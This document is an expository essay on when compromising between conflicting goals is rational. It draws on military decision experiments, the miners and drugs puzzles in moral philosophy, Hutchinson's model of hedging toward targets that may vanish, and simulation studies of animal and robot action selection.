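Smith and Dodd also consider a commander who can change his plan during the mission. If the delays in the two tasks have separate causes, a slow evacuation gives him a reason to abandon it and turn to the other task. But if he thinks the delays reflect his own unit's slowness, he has no reason to expect the other task to go faster. If he also cares equally about both tasks, he should finish the evacuation first.

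The commander should also finish the evacuation first if securing the districts counts as a success only once the civilians are out. The two objectives are then no longer independent, and his utility function contains the product of their scores. Headquarters can encourage commanders to act alike by describing the mission this way. An enemy can have the opposite effect by obstructing an evacuation early on, which can make the commander less sure how long everything will take and push him towards the situation where his best choices are far apart.

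### What commanders did in experiments

The model grew out of experiments in which serving and experienced commanders made decisions in simulated operations, under uncertainty and with objectives that could conflict. Dodd, Moffat and Smith (2006), in *Discontinuity in decision-making when objectives conflict*, analysed data from such experiments and found that a particular class of utility functions could represent the decisions. They used the geometry of those functions to classify the kinds of decision that commanders made when objectives conflicted. They also concluded that the commander's personality, training, experience and history were central to the form of the function.

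According to Smith and Dodd, competent commanders mostly acted as if they were maximising expected utility. In the experiments, only one kind of scenario was liable to undermine this seriously. No action in it did well on both objectives, but two did fairly well, each by ignoring one of them. Some commanders might then become hypervigilant, searching in panic for a way out, or suppress the decision altogether. In the published version, Smith and Dodd (2012) write that in such conflicts the apparent rationality of even experienced commanders "often evaporates".

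This only partly supports the maximisation view. It suggests that trained people can often combine two objectives as the theory recommends. But Smith and Dodd do not report how many commanders took part, how often they departed from the theory or what they chose instead, so it is hard to judge how strong the pattern was.

In the difficult scenarios, two different kinds of behaviour can look erratic. A commander who switches from restraint to full attack after a minor report may be maximising expected utility, since a small change in information can abruptly change his best choice. But one who freezes until both good options are gone is not maximising it, unless waiting brings him something he values. An observer who noted only that commanders behaved inconsistently could not distinguish the two.

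Mathieson (2003), in *Socio-Technical Systems*, reported that personality significantly affected which course of action Navy and Army commanders chose. The effect was at least as important as the change in information that the digitisation plans of the time would have brought. Mathieson, who worked at the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, was sceptical of decision theories based on a rational treatment of utility. He pointed to evidence from patients with brain damage that reasoning depends on emotional processes working properly.

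His point is more about how people reach decisions than about which decisions are best. A commander could choose the even split because he feels he mustn't abandon either task, and it would still be the best plan if λ is 1. But personality raises a different problem for the maximisation view. If a commander's temperament and history can change the shape of his utility function, an analyst may be able to find a function that fits almost anything he does.

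### Whether a utility could explain any behaviour

An analyst could say that Buridan's donkey valued standing still above everything else, and so maximised its utility by starving. Similarly, one could assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else. Every agent would then be a maximiser, so calling a compromise rational would be uninformative.

The objection is correct if the analyst may choose any utility function after seeing the behaviour. But the arguments in this section use only functions in which the goals are given and an action's utility is a sum, with fixed positive weights, of how far it advances each goal. The donkey's goals are food and water, so no such function can make standing still better than eating.

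More generally, an agent with a utility function of this kind never takes a dominated option, provided its score for each goal rises with any progress toward that goal. It is also indifferent between the two gambles described earlier, one of which achieves either both goals or neither, while the other achieves exactly one. Someone who strongly prefers one of these gambles may be rational, but she isn't adding up independent goals.

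Smith and Dodd's model also implies that if a commander's daring, r, rises and nothing else changes, his chosen intensity should never fall. A higher intensity offers at least as much tactical gain as a lower one and does at least as much strategic damage. Increasing r gives the extra gain more weight and leaves the damage unchanged, so if the higher intensity was better before, it is still better. A commander who engaged less after learning that the tactical objective had become more important would contradict the model, provided he had learned nothing else that mattered.

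Even with these restrictions, we can learn little about a person's scores and weights from a single compromise. Suppose the man on the road lives at 0.4. He would choose exactly this point if he had the concave scores in the table, with c equal to 1, and put a weight of 0.6 on work. He would also choose it if his scores were almost linear, with c equal to 0.1, and the weight on work were 0.51.

A second choice can separate them. Suppose his employer wants him in the office more often, and the weight on work rises by 0.05. His best position then moves from 0.4 to 0.35 if c is 1, but all the way to A if c is 0.1. Economists who infer utilities from behaviour therefore look at many choices.

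An analyst can also measure the scores separately, which leaves fewer things to adjust. In the time-splitting example, the analyst could use records of earlier missions to estimate how often units finish such tasks within a given time. Only the relative importance of the tasks would then be left to choose. If the records showed that λ was 4, no choice of weights would justify an even split. The chance of finishing a task would be convex over the whole 2 units, so the commander would always do best to spend all the time on one task.

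The commander could still defend an even split by saying that he saw little point in completing only one of the tasks. That would be a different utility function, and his headquarters could compare it with the objectives in his mission statement. Commanders also know that they will have to justify their actions in a review, which makes it harder to invent a utility function once the mission is over.

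## Compromise when the goals are uncertain

An agent with a single goal can still face something like a compromise when it doesn't know which action will achieve that goal. The most sensible action may then be one the agent knows is not the best.

### Miners and drugs

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in, all ten survive. If they block the other one, all the water goes to the miners and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns.

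Suppose the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Wherever the miners are, blocking the right shaft would save one more of them than blocking neither. The rescuers know this, but they don't know which shaft is the right one, and a wrong guess would kill nine more miners than blocking neither.

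This table has the same form as the earlier food and water table. The two possible locations replace the two goals, and their probabilities replace the weights. Blocking neither shaft is like going to the East site, and no other action dominates it, because none does better in both columns. It is the best choice as long as neither shaft has more than a 90 per cent chance of containing the miners.

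The verdict doesn't depend on taking averages, because a rescuer who compared only the worst outcome of each action would also block neither, which guarantees nine survivors. Kolodny and MacFarlane think the same verdict follows from most reasonable moral theories. But it does depend on nine survivors being worth almost as much as ten. If the rescuers cared only about saving all ten, blocking neither would be useless to them and they should guess.

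*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes a medical version that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson says she should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do more good.

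Here the gap between the outcomes matters more than the odds, so the drug most likely to be the best one can still be a bad choice. Suppose relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000. Even if Jill were 99 per cent sure that B was the cure, its expected utility would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, far less than the 8 for relief.

### The dispute over "ought"

It can sound odd to claim that people ought to do what they know is not best. Kolodny and MacFarlane illustrate this with an argument by cases. The miners are in either A or B. If they are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. So it seems to follow that the rescuers either ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the verdict that they ought to block neither.

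Objectivists accept the conclusion of this argument. In their view, what someone ought to do depends on all the facts, including those she doesn't know, so the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Mason reports that Fred Feldman applies this view to a case like Jill's and insists that the right drug is the one that would actually be best.

An obvious objection is that nobody can follow this instruction without knowing the facts. G. E. Moore replied that we may be justified in saying that we ought to do something if it is probably the best action. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that this cannot support blocking neither shaft, which certainly isn't the best action. They also think Moore's reply fails at a blind junction on a country road. There is very probably no other car, so speeding through is very probably the best action, but a driver would not be justified in saying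 that she ought to do it. If the only hazard were a puddle, she might be. The outcomes rank the same from best to worst in both cases, so she cannot decide what to do from that ranking alone.

Perspectivists hold that what someone ought to do depends on her evidence, which gives the expected answer about the miners and the drugs. But they have difficulty explaining advice. If a rescuer says she ought to block neither shaft, someone who knows that the miners are in A may reply, "No, you ought to block A." This seems to correct her, but if her claim was only about what her own evidence supported, it was true and there was nothing to correct. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, defends perspectivism while treating such advice as a challenge the view must meet.

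Many philosophers say that "ought" has an objective sense and a subjective one. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the adviser and the rescuer would then be talking past each other. They also describe an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the flow of water better than the rescuers do. He can see that blocking A would save exactly nine wherever the miners are, while blocking neither would save all or none, so he tells the rescuers to block A. This is not the best action given all the facts or given what the rescuers know, so his advice would need a third sense of "ought". It is also another compromise between possibilities, since blocking A is now the action that is best in neither state.

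Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution keeps a single "ought" and rejects the argument by cases. They deny that "if P, then Q" and "P" together always establish "Q". When we suppose that the miners are in A, we add to the information on which the "ought" depends. The rescuers don't have this added information, so they can't apply the conclusion to their actual situation.

Wolfgang Schwarz suggests making "ought" depend on information by ranking each possibility by the expected value of the act performed in it. Every possibility in which the rescuers block a shaft then scores 5, even if they happen to block the right one, and every possibility in which they block neither scores 9. If we ranked possibilities by their outcomes alone, it would follow that the rescuers ought to block a shaft, since the best possibilities are plausibly those in which they happen to block the right one.

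A further puzzle arises if the rescuers consider blocking a shaft without specifying which one. Wherever the miners are, the objectively best action is a way of blocking a shaft. On the assumption that people ought to do whatever follows from what they ought to do, the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft, and they can know this, yet they would be foolish to do it. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, conclude that knowing our objective "oughts" does not give them more authority over our choices. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the assumption instead. Blocking a shaft includes blocking the wrong one, and it cannot be true that someone objectively ought to do something that would kill everyone.

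Philosophers also disagree about whether a theory of "ought" must be a usable guide. Philip Fox argues that objectivism is false because a theory can at least sometimes guide action correctly, which would be impossible if objectivism were true. According to *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, an argument of this general kind fails, and objectivists can accept that an "ought" should guide action.

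Mason defends a form of perspectivism, but not on the ground that it guides action, because what a reasonable person would do may not guide someone less reasonable. She discusses a counterexample from Holly Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*. A doctor has three treatments, and knows the worst that each could do but not how likely it is. One could take away the use of a foot, and the other two could take away the use of a hand, which is worse. A better-informed colleague tells him only that the treatment that threatens the foot does not have the best prospects. The doctor may still have good reason to choose it, just as Jill has good reason to choose a drug that she knows isn't the best. Mason points out that the example fails if the best prospects are those supported by the doctor's own beliefs, because he doesn't have his colleague's probabilities.

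For someone judging whether a compromise is rational, much of this dispute is about what to call the action. An objectivist can say that blocking neither shaft is objectively wrong and also that a sensible rescuer would do it, but she can't infer from the objective verdict that the rescuer reasoned badly. Similarly, if the walker in the field heads between two targets and neither disappears, a straight path would have been better, but this alone does not show that she made a mistake.

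### A target that may vanish

Blocking neither shaft saves nine people without any further decision, whereas the walker's detour can help her only through what she does afterwards.

Suppose she starts at (0, 0), and the targets are at (−6, 8) and (6, 8), each 10 steps away. After she has taken 8 steps, one target vanishes with probability p, and it is equally likely to be either one. She sees at once whether a target has vanished. She wants to reach a target in as few steps as possible.

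If she heads for the midpoint at (0, 8), she arrives after 8 steps. At least one target remains, and each is 6 steps from the midpoint, so she always needs 14 steps in total.

If she heads straight for one target, after 8 steps she is 2 steps from it and about 10.92 from the other. With probability p/2, the target she was heading for vanishes and she needs 18.92 steps in all. Otherwise she needs 10, so she averages 10 + 4.46p steps. The midpoint route is better only if p is greater than about 0.90.

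She could also aim slightly inside one target and then turn to whichever target is better to finish at. The table gives the best such heading, in degrees from the direction of the nearer target towards the midpoint.

| p | Steps if straight | Steps via midpoint | Best heading (degrees inside) | Steps with best heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 14.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 10.45 | 14.00 | 0.5 | 10.44 |
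| 0.5 | 12.23 | 14.00 | 3.6 | 12.18 |
| 0.9 | 14.01 | 14.00 | 12.3 | 13.73 |
| 1 | 14.46 | 14.00 | 36.9 (the midpoint) | 14.00 |

A slight turn is worthwhile whenever p is above zero. If she aims 1 degree inside, after 8 steps she is 0.006 steps further from the nearer target but 0.123 steps closer to the other. This is worthwhile if p is above about 0.09. If p is smaller, she should turn less. Halving a small turn roughly halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, so some turn is always small enough to be worthwhile.

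The full detour to the midpoint is best only if one target is certain to disappear. Each target is then equally likely to remain, so the expected distance left to travel depends on the sum of the distances to the two targets. That sum is at least 12, the distance between the targets, and it equals 12 at the midpoint.

The bend helps only because the walker notices a disappearance while she can still change course without many extra steps. If she couldn't tell whether a target had gone until she reached its location, going straight would take 10 + 6p steps on average and going via the midpoint would take 14 + 6p. The detour would add 4 steps however likely a disappearance was. Staying close to both goals is useful when the agent may learn more about them on the way and can still act on it.

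The savings are also small. When p is 0.5, the best bend saves the walker about a twentieth of a step out of 12.

### Hutchinson's two taxis

In *Bet-hedging when Targets May Disappear* (1999), the biologist John Hutchinson studied a more realistic form of this problem. He introduces it with a customer who wants either of two taxis on the far side of a wide road. Other people may take one or both before she gets there. If she heads between the taxis and the nearer one leaves, she is closer to the other than if she had walked straight towards the nearer one. But the curved path is longer, which gives someone else more time to take the nearer taxi.

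The taxis stand for any goal that may disappear before an animal or plant reaches it, like the calling frogs in Crabbe's example. A fish may flee towards a hole in a reef that another fish occupies first. A shoot may grow towards a gap in the forest canopy that a competitor fills before it arrives.

Hutchinson calls the individual that approaches a target the "hunter", even when it is a female looking for a mate. In his model, the hunter moves on a flat surface, knows exactly where the targets are and sees immediately when one disappears. The targets stay still, have equal value and never return, and no new ones appear. Each has the same constant chance of disappearing, regardless of what the hunter or the other targets do. The hunter knows this chance and has no competitors.

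The hunt ends when the hunter reaches a target or none is left. The hunter should therefore maximise its chance of reaching a target. Unlike the walker in the example above, it doesn't care how long the journey takes.

### Working backwards to the best path

Hutchinson could not find the best paths with a formula, so he used dynamic programming, a method that solves the last stage of a problem first and works backwards.

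In the last stage, only one target is left, and the hunter should go straight to it. The chance that the target is still there when the hunter arrives is e^(−rd), where r is the rate of disappearance per unit of distance and d is the distance to the target. If r is 0.5 and d is 1, the chance is about 0.61.

When both targets remain, the hunter takes a small step and one of four things happens during it. Let q be the chance that a given target survives the step. Both survive with probability q², only the left one survives with probability q(1 − q), only the right one survives with the same probability, and otherwise both are gone. The value of taking a step to a new point is therefore

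q² × V + q(1 − q) × (L + R)

where V is the hunter's chance of success from the new point with both targets present, and L and R are its chances with only the left or only the right target present. With r at 0.5 and a step of 0.1 units, q is about 0.951. Both targets then survive the step about 90.5 per cent of the time.

L and R are known from the last stage, but V is not. To find it, Hutchinson laid a grid over the landscape with the targets on grid points. At a target, the chance of success is 1. He then calculated V at the four grid points nearest each target by assuming that a hunter there goes straight to the target. He worked outwards from these points. At each new point, he tried headings a degree or less apart, estimated V for each from neighbouring points where he had already calculated it, and kept the heading with the highest estimate.

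Once the two valued regions met, each point's value depended on neighbours whose values were still changing, so the program went over the grid repeatedly until the values settled. It then drew a path by placing a hunter at a starting point and moving it one unit at a time in the best direction.

A hunter on the line midway between the targets should turn either left or right, but a program that estimates the best direction by averaging the directions at nearby points sends it along that line. The same error sent the averaging robot into the post. Hutchinson therefore had to write his program to use only points on the hunter's own side of the line.

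Hutchinson originally found that estimating V between grid points required fitting curves and that straight lines gave false results. In a later note, he says that straight lines can be adequate, though curves are often more accurate, and that both can fail when disappearances are rare and the values of different headings are almost equal.

### The shape of the best path

The best path is a curve that starts between the two targets and bends towards one of them. For a hunter that starts equally far from both, the path generally curves more as disappearances become more likely. At extremely high rates of disappearance it becomes straighter again, because the hunter should dash for the nearer target.

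More surprisingly, the best path stays curved as the rate r approaches zero. The hunter fails only if both targets disappear before it can reach one, so when r is small, its chance of failing is roughly r² multiplied by a number that depends only on the path. The path that minimizes this number is the same whether r is 0.01 or 0.001. At such low rates, the benefit and the drawback of curving are both almost zero.

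The walker's best bend shrinks to nothing as p falls, because every extra step counts against her. Hutchinson found similarly that the best paths became straighter when he added a small chance that something would interrupt the hunt altogether. These paths approached a straight line as disappearances became rare, and they were also less curved if the hunter could take both targets in succession. Real animals usually have other uses for their time, so even an animal that hedges perfectly may follow a nearly straight path.

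He compared the best path with three simpler rules. A hunter could go straight to the nearer target, step in whatever direction most increases the total volume of the calls, or move as if each target pulled it with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The results below are for r = 0.5 and two targets 1 unit apart, with the hunter starting 1 unit from both but very slightly closer to one.

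| Rule | Length of path | Chance of reaching neither target |
|---|---|---|
| Best path | 1.018 | 0.191 |
| Straight to the nearer target | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| Steepest increase in volume | 1.309 | 0.207 |
| Combined pull of both targets | 1.342 | 0.210 |

Going straight fails only 1.4 per cent more often than the best path. The two rules that combine the signals fail 9 and 10 per cent more often, because they keep the hunter near the middle for too long. From this starting point, compromising too much is considerably worse than not compromising at all. The rules can rank differently at other starting points, and they all produce the same path if the hunter is in line with both targets.

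Hutchinson thought that even this small advantage might be enough for natural selection to favour hedging. Crabbe later extended the technique and measured the gain in a much wider range of simulated situations.

### Groups, herds and leks

With three targets, hedging also affects which target the hunter should choose. Suppose a customer sees two taxis parked together and a third on its own. She may do best to walk towards the pair, even if the single taxi is closer, because at least one of the two will probably still be there when she arrives.

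Hutchinson mapped this choice by dividing the landscape into zones of attraction. Each zone contains the starting points from which the hunter ends up at a particular place if no target disappears. A hunter on the line between the pair and the single target should choose the single target only if it is less than about two-thirds as far away as the pair, for example within about 20 metres when the pair is 30 metres away. If the chance of interruption is high enough, the hunter should choose whichever is closer.

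The gain from hedging was small here too. Averaged over 108 starting points, the best policy failed 20.1 per cent of the time, and going straight to the nearest target failed 20.2 per cent.

Experiments with loudspeakers give some support to the prediction about groups. Hutchinson cites several studies in which female frogs or insects preferred grouped loudspeakers to a single one at the same distance. Other studies found no significant difference, and one species of frog clearly preferred the single speaker. These are weak tests, because females could prefer a group for many other reasons. A stronger test would be to move the single speaker closer until the females switched to it, but Hutchinson knew of no experiment that had done this.

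If hunters prefer groups, we might expect targets to gather in them. Males that call for mates often form groups called leks, although each male then has rivals beside him. A third taxi that parks beside another faces the same trade-off, because the two must share the customers they attract. Parking there is worthwhile only if a pair attracts at least twice as many customers as a lone taxi.

Hutchinson tested what happens when one target moves a short distance away from a group of three. In every version he tried, moving away made that target more likely to be reached. The increase was smallest when hunters came from a large, fixed area around the group, where the expected number of hunters reaching the target rose from 0.306 to 0.323. Prey should therefore stay in the herd, but males should leave the lek, so hedging by females cannot by itself explain why leks form.

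Hedging does make leaving less profitable, however. If the hunters in that version had gone straight to the nearest target, the leaver's number would have risen to 0.350, so hedging removes more than half of the gain. A male therefore loses less by staying in a lek than he would if females never hedged. Similarly, prey gain less by staying in a herd, so costs such as competition for food could outweigh the protection. Hutchinson suggests that hedging might contribute to tighter leks and looser herds.

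### Not knowing which goal is worth having

The taxi customer knows that either taxi would do and is uncertain only about which one she can reach. In other cases, both goals are reachable, but it is unclear which is worth having. A female frog, for example, may be unable to judge a male's quality until she gets close to him. Hutchinson reports from unpublished work that this uncertainty favours similar curved paths. By first heading between two males, the female stays close to an alternative in case her preferred male proves unsuitable, and she may also be able to compare them better.

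Unlike the frog, who can learn what she needs to know by getting closer, a person who is unsure which moral view is correct may never find out. Moral hedging means choosing an action that does reasonably well on each view she takes seriously. Suppose a donor must give all her money to one project and finds two views equally plausible: that only human welfare matters, and that animal welfare matters most. A clinic scores 10 on the first view and 0 on the second, and an animal sanctuary scores 0 and 10. A project to stop disease spreading between farm animals and people scores 7 on both. Its expected score is 7, compared with 5 for each of the others, so she chooses it even though neither view ranks it first.

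The donor's choice resembles the miners' case, but both columns there count lives saved, while hers come from different moral views. If the view that favours animals also implies that much more is at stake, its scores might need to be multiplied by three. The sanctuary would then have an expected score of 15 and the disease project 14, so she should choose the sanctuary. She could not settle whether to multiply by gathering more evidence about what the projects achieve.

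The donor also lacks the walker's reason to stay close to both goals, unless she expects to learn something. She could keep the money for a year if she thinks she will understand the moral question better by then. Otherwise, waiting only delays the good that any of the three projects would do.

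## How much compromise gains in simulations

In *Defining the Action Selection Problem*, Tyrrell (1992) argued that an animal needs to be able to compromise to choose its actions well. He objected to four well-known models of animal behaviour, including one by Lorenz, because the modelled animal first picks its most urgent need and then the best action for that need alone. It therefore cannot favour an action for serving several needs moderately well.

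An animal close to a hazard would therefore run directly away from it, even if going east to food and water would also avoid the hazard. This shows that an animal can lose something by never compromising, but not how much. Several researchers have used simulations that help to estimate the loss.

### A simpler controller for Tyrrell's animal

The animal in Tyrrell's simulated world is a small male omnivore, and its score is the number of times it mates in its lifetime. It usually misperceives anything that isn't right beside it. Tyrrell tested five mechanisms for controlling the animal and recommended his own as close to optimal. His mechanism weighs all the animal's needs at every moment.

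In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson gave the same animal a controller called Edmund, which works down a list of priorities and mostly attends to one need at a time. The animal flees if it detects a predator, and otherwise pursues a mate if it detects one. If it detects neither, it may go home because night is falling, look around, eat or drink, explore, or sleep. Going home and looking around each drop off the list for a few turns after use, so the animal can attend to needs lower on the list.

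Bryson compared the two controllers in Tyrrell's standard world and his three variants, and then in the same four worlds with much less food. The table gives the average number of matings.

| World | Edmund, usual food | Tyrrell's mechanism, usual food | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's mechanism, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
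| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With the usual amount of food, Edmund averaged 8.5 matings across the four worlds and Tyrrell's mechanism averaged 8.3, which was not a statistically significant difference. With scarce food, Edmund averaged 8.3 and Tyrrell's mechanism 6.1, a significant difference. Tyrrell's mechanism did clearly better than Edmund in variant 3, where running and mating use less energy and some activities are more or less conspicuous than in the standard world.

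Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 adjustable thresholds compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's mechanism. Bryson argued that finding a good design is the main obstacle to building an intelligent agent, so an agent may do better to ignore some of the available information if this makes it easier to design.

These results do not isolate the effect of compromise, because the controllers differed in many other ways. Bryson tuned six of Edmund's thresholds by trying thousands of random settings, which raised its score by 25 per cent. That gain is larger than Edmund's final lead in any world with the usual amount of food.

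Edmund also still combined some needs. Late in the design, Bryson removed the only part she counted as choosing a compromise candidate, which concerned food and other resources. But she had already changed how the animal chose its direction when pursuing a mate, so that it took cliffs and other animals into account as it ran, because it kept falling off the cliffs and running into the animals. The comparison is therefore better evidence that an animal need not weigh all its needs at every moment than that it can do without compromise.

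### Switching between goals

Humphrys compared winner-take-all methods, which carry out one module's preferred action, with compromise methods, which can choose an action that no module prefers. Suppose a robot can go left, ahead or right, and two of its modules value these moves as follows:

| Move | Value for putting out fires | Value for cleaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 3 | 13 |
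| Ahead | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Right | 2 | 7 | 9 |

A method that adds up the modules' values sends the robot ahead, although that move doesn't have the highest value for either module. Humphrys's own method, W-learning, measures how much each module loses when the robot follows another module's proposal. The fire module loses 8 if the robot goes right, while the cleaning module loses only 4 if it goes left, so the robot goes left. It cannot go ahead because neither module proposes that move, but here it loses only 1 point out of 14 as a result.

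In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys tested W-learning on a simulated robot with eight modules. The robot had to put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way, pick up dirt and recharge itself. With W-learning, it averaged 13.4 points per 100 steps. A program with strict priorities, which dealt with people only when there was no fire and with dirt only when there were neither fires nor people, averaged 8.6.

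W-learning scored over 50 per cent more while taking only actions that some module had proposed. It did this by switching between goals according to what the robot could gain or lose at that moment. For example, when a wall blocked the way to a fire, the fire module would lose less by waiting, so other modules could take over more easily.

However, a search program had adjusted the W-learning robot's rewards to raise its score, while Humphrys wrote the rival program by hand. He reports elsewhere that W-learning did worse on the same robot problem than a simpler winner-take-all rule, at least when each module had information about only its own part of the situation. The simpler rule follows the module with the highest expected reward, regardless of what the other modules would lose. Humphrys thought W-learning might do better in a world with more opportunities to serve several goals.

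### Two targets that may vanish

In 2004, Crabbe studied the value of blends more directly by applying Hutchinson's grid technique to an agent trying to reach either of two targets, when either may vanish on the way. In the proceedings edited by Bryson and colleagues, he reports that the best compromise did only slightly better than the best strategy that didn't compromise. The other known rules for compromising did worse than heading for the target with the higher expected utility.

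An example shows why the gain from compromise can be so small. Suppose two targets are each worth 100, and are 40 steps from the agent and 40 steps from each other. Each target has a 0.995 chance of surviving each step. An agent that picks one target and never changes its mind has an expected utility of about 82. An agent that goes straight towards one target but turns to the other if the first vanishes has an expected utility of about 95.6.

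No route can do better than 96.7, because the agent needs at least 40 steps to reach either target, and the chance that at least one target survives that long is 1 − (1 − 0.818)², or about 0.967. Being able to switch targets therefore adds almost 14 points here, while compromising on the route can add at most another 1.1.

This limit is less informative when targets vanish more often, because it allows a larger gain. But the actual gain may still be small, as it was in Hutchinson's model.

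The gain is also small because expected utility usually changes little near the best heading. An agent that aims a few degrees off walks almost the same path. If the straight heading is already close to the best one, even a perfect calculation cannot improve on it much.

Crabbe concluded that animals seeming to compromise between two targets are either using an unknown strategy or doing it for another reason. He suggested, for example, that the ears of a frog or cricket might average the positions of two calling males before the animal makes a choice, so its curved path would be a side effect of how it hears.

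### A target and a danger

In his 2005 study, Crabbe turned to the case in which compromise had seemed most obviously useful, where an agent has one target to approach and one danger to avoid. The agent moves one unit per step on a flat surface. Reaching the target is worth 100, and being struck by the danger is worth −100. The target is at (50, 90) and the danger at (60, 50). On each step, the target remains with a probability between 0.95 and just under 1, and the danger with a probability between 0.5 and just under 1.

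If the danger remains, it may strike. Crabbe used four functions to relate the chance of a strike to the agent's distance from the danger. Three, which he called Linear A, Linear B and Exponential, make a strike impossible beyond 20 units. The fourth, Sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that leaves some chance of a strike at any distance. The table shows the chance of a strike on one step for the first three.

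| Distance from the danger | Linear A | Linear B | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 7.5% | 94% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 75% |
| 19 | 4% | 0.5% | 10% |

Crabbe approximated the best behaviour with the same grid technique, extended to include the chance of a strike. If only the danger remained, the agent would move out of range.

He compared the best behaviour with three simpler strategies from 200 starting points:

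- **Direct** heads straight for the target and ignores the danger.
- **Max-goal** heads for the target when it is outside the danger zone, which is the area within 20 units of the danger. Inside the zone, it runs directly away from the danger.
- **Skirt** also heads for the target and runs from the danger if it starts inside the zone. But if its next step would take it into the zone, it follows the edge until the way to the target is clear.

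The Direct strategy did less than half as well as the other strategies overall, and about a sixth as well when starting inside the danger zone. The table shows Crabbe's figures for the other strategies, as percentage improvements in average expected utility. "Opposite" refers to starting points on the far side of the danger from the target.

| Cases | Skirt over max-goal | Best over max-goal | Best over skirt |
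|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.1% | 29.6% | 0.1% |
| Opposite | 63.3% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Inside the danger zone | 26.1% | 26.2% | 0.01% |
| Linear A | 40.8% | 40.9% | 0.02% |
| Linear B | 13.1% | 13.5% | 0.1% |
| Exponential | 48.5% | 48.6% | 0.03% |
| Sigmoid | 15.2% | 16.7% | 0.2% |

These figures are not quite consistent. If the best behaviour beat max-goal by 29.6 per cent and skirt beat it by 29.1 per cent, the best behaviour should have beaten skirt by about 0.4 per cent, not 0.1. For Sigmoid, the same calculation gives 1.3 per cent instead of 0.2. Crabbe's text also gives the overall lead over max-goal as 26 per cent. The best behaviour's lead over skirt is still small on any of these figures.

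### When the best action was a compromise

Crabbe expected the best agent to compromise inside the danger zone by moving away from the danger and towards the target at the same time. But with Linear A and a danger that was likely to stay, the agent hardly compromised. It moved directly away from the danger and ignored the target until it was out of the danger's range.

This is because the agent risks far more by staying in the danger zone for another step than by reaching the target a step later. At 10 units from a danger that remains with probability 0.99, the agent has about a 40 per cent chance of being struck on each step. An extra step in the zone therefore puts about 40 points at risk, as well as the agent's chance of reaching the target. If the target survives each step with probability 0.995, arriving one step later loses the agent at most half a point. Almost any heading that keeps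 the agent in danger for longer is then too risky.

The balance changes if the target is likely to vanish and the danger is mild. With Linear B at the same distance and a danger that remains with probability 0.5, the chance of a strike is only 2.5 per cent. If the target survives each step with probability 0.95, arriving one step later can lose up to 5 points. Under conditions like these, Crabbe found much more compromise inside the zone.

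He also found compromise outside the zone, when the agent started on the opposite side of it from the target. If the danger was likely to stay, the agent turned early to take the shortest path around it. This surprised him, because a controller that responds to danger only at close range would not have turned yet.

With Sigmoid, the best agent seemed to ignore the danger completely when very close to it, and Crabbe could not explain this. The behavior might come from an error in the calculation. An agent that close will probably be struck whichever way it goes, so all headings have nearly the same expected utility, and a small error could change which one looks best.

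### Skirting already combines the goals

Compromise seems very valuable compared with max-goal but almost worthless compared with skirt, because skirt already takes both goals into account. Except with Sigmoid, when an agent is at the edge of the danger zone, every step that stays outside is equally safe, and skirt uses the target's position to choose among them.

A step along the edge is not strictly a compromise action, since no other step is better for avoiding the danger. But the whole route is a detour that serves both goals. Max-goal cannot produce this route because it bases each step on only one goal. An agent using it zigzags in and out of the zone along the edge and takes much longer to reach the target. Crabbe called skirt a mostly greedy strategy, but in his conclusion he described it as minimally able to compromise.

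His results therefore suggest that taking some account of the danger while heading for the target helps a great deal, and that a simple rule for doing so is nearly as good as the best possible path. They don't show that an agent could safely consider one goal at a time.

Even when the best path clearly differs from skirting, it may raise expected utility only slightly. Suppose the agent starts at (60, 10), with the danger almost directly between it and the target. The shortest path around the zone turns aside at once and takes about 86 steps. Under skirt, the agent walks straight ahead until it meets the zone, then follows the edge, which takes about 90.5 steps. If the danger never leaves and the target survives each step with probability 0.995, the expected utility is about 65 for the shortest path and 63.5 for skirt, a difference of 2 per cent. From many other starting points, the straight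 path to the target misses the zone, so skirt already gives the best path if the danger cannot strike outside the zone.

An agent would have to do the whole grid calculation to gain this small improvement. To use Skirt, it only needs to know where the target and the danger are and how far the danger zone extends.

### Choosing where to go

Crabbe expected compromise to be much more valuable when the alternatives are different places to go. In his example of an agent that needs two resources, the agent should choose the third site, with its poorer supplies of both, over visiting both good sources when

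a₃ + b₃ − c(d₃) > a₁ + b₂ − c(d₁ + d₁₂)

Here a₃ and b₃ are the amounts at the third site, and a₁ and b₂ are the amounts at the good sources. The agent is a distance d₃ from the third site and d₁ from the first good source, the good sources are d₁₂ apart, and c is the penalty for travelling a given distance.

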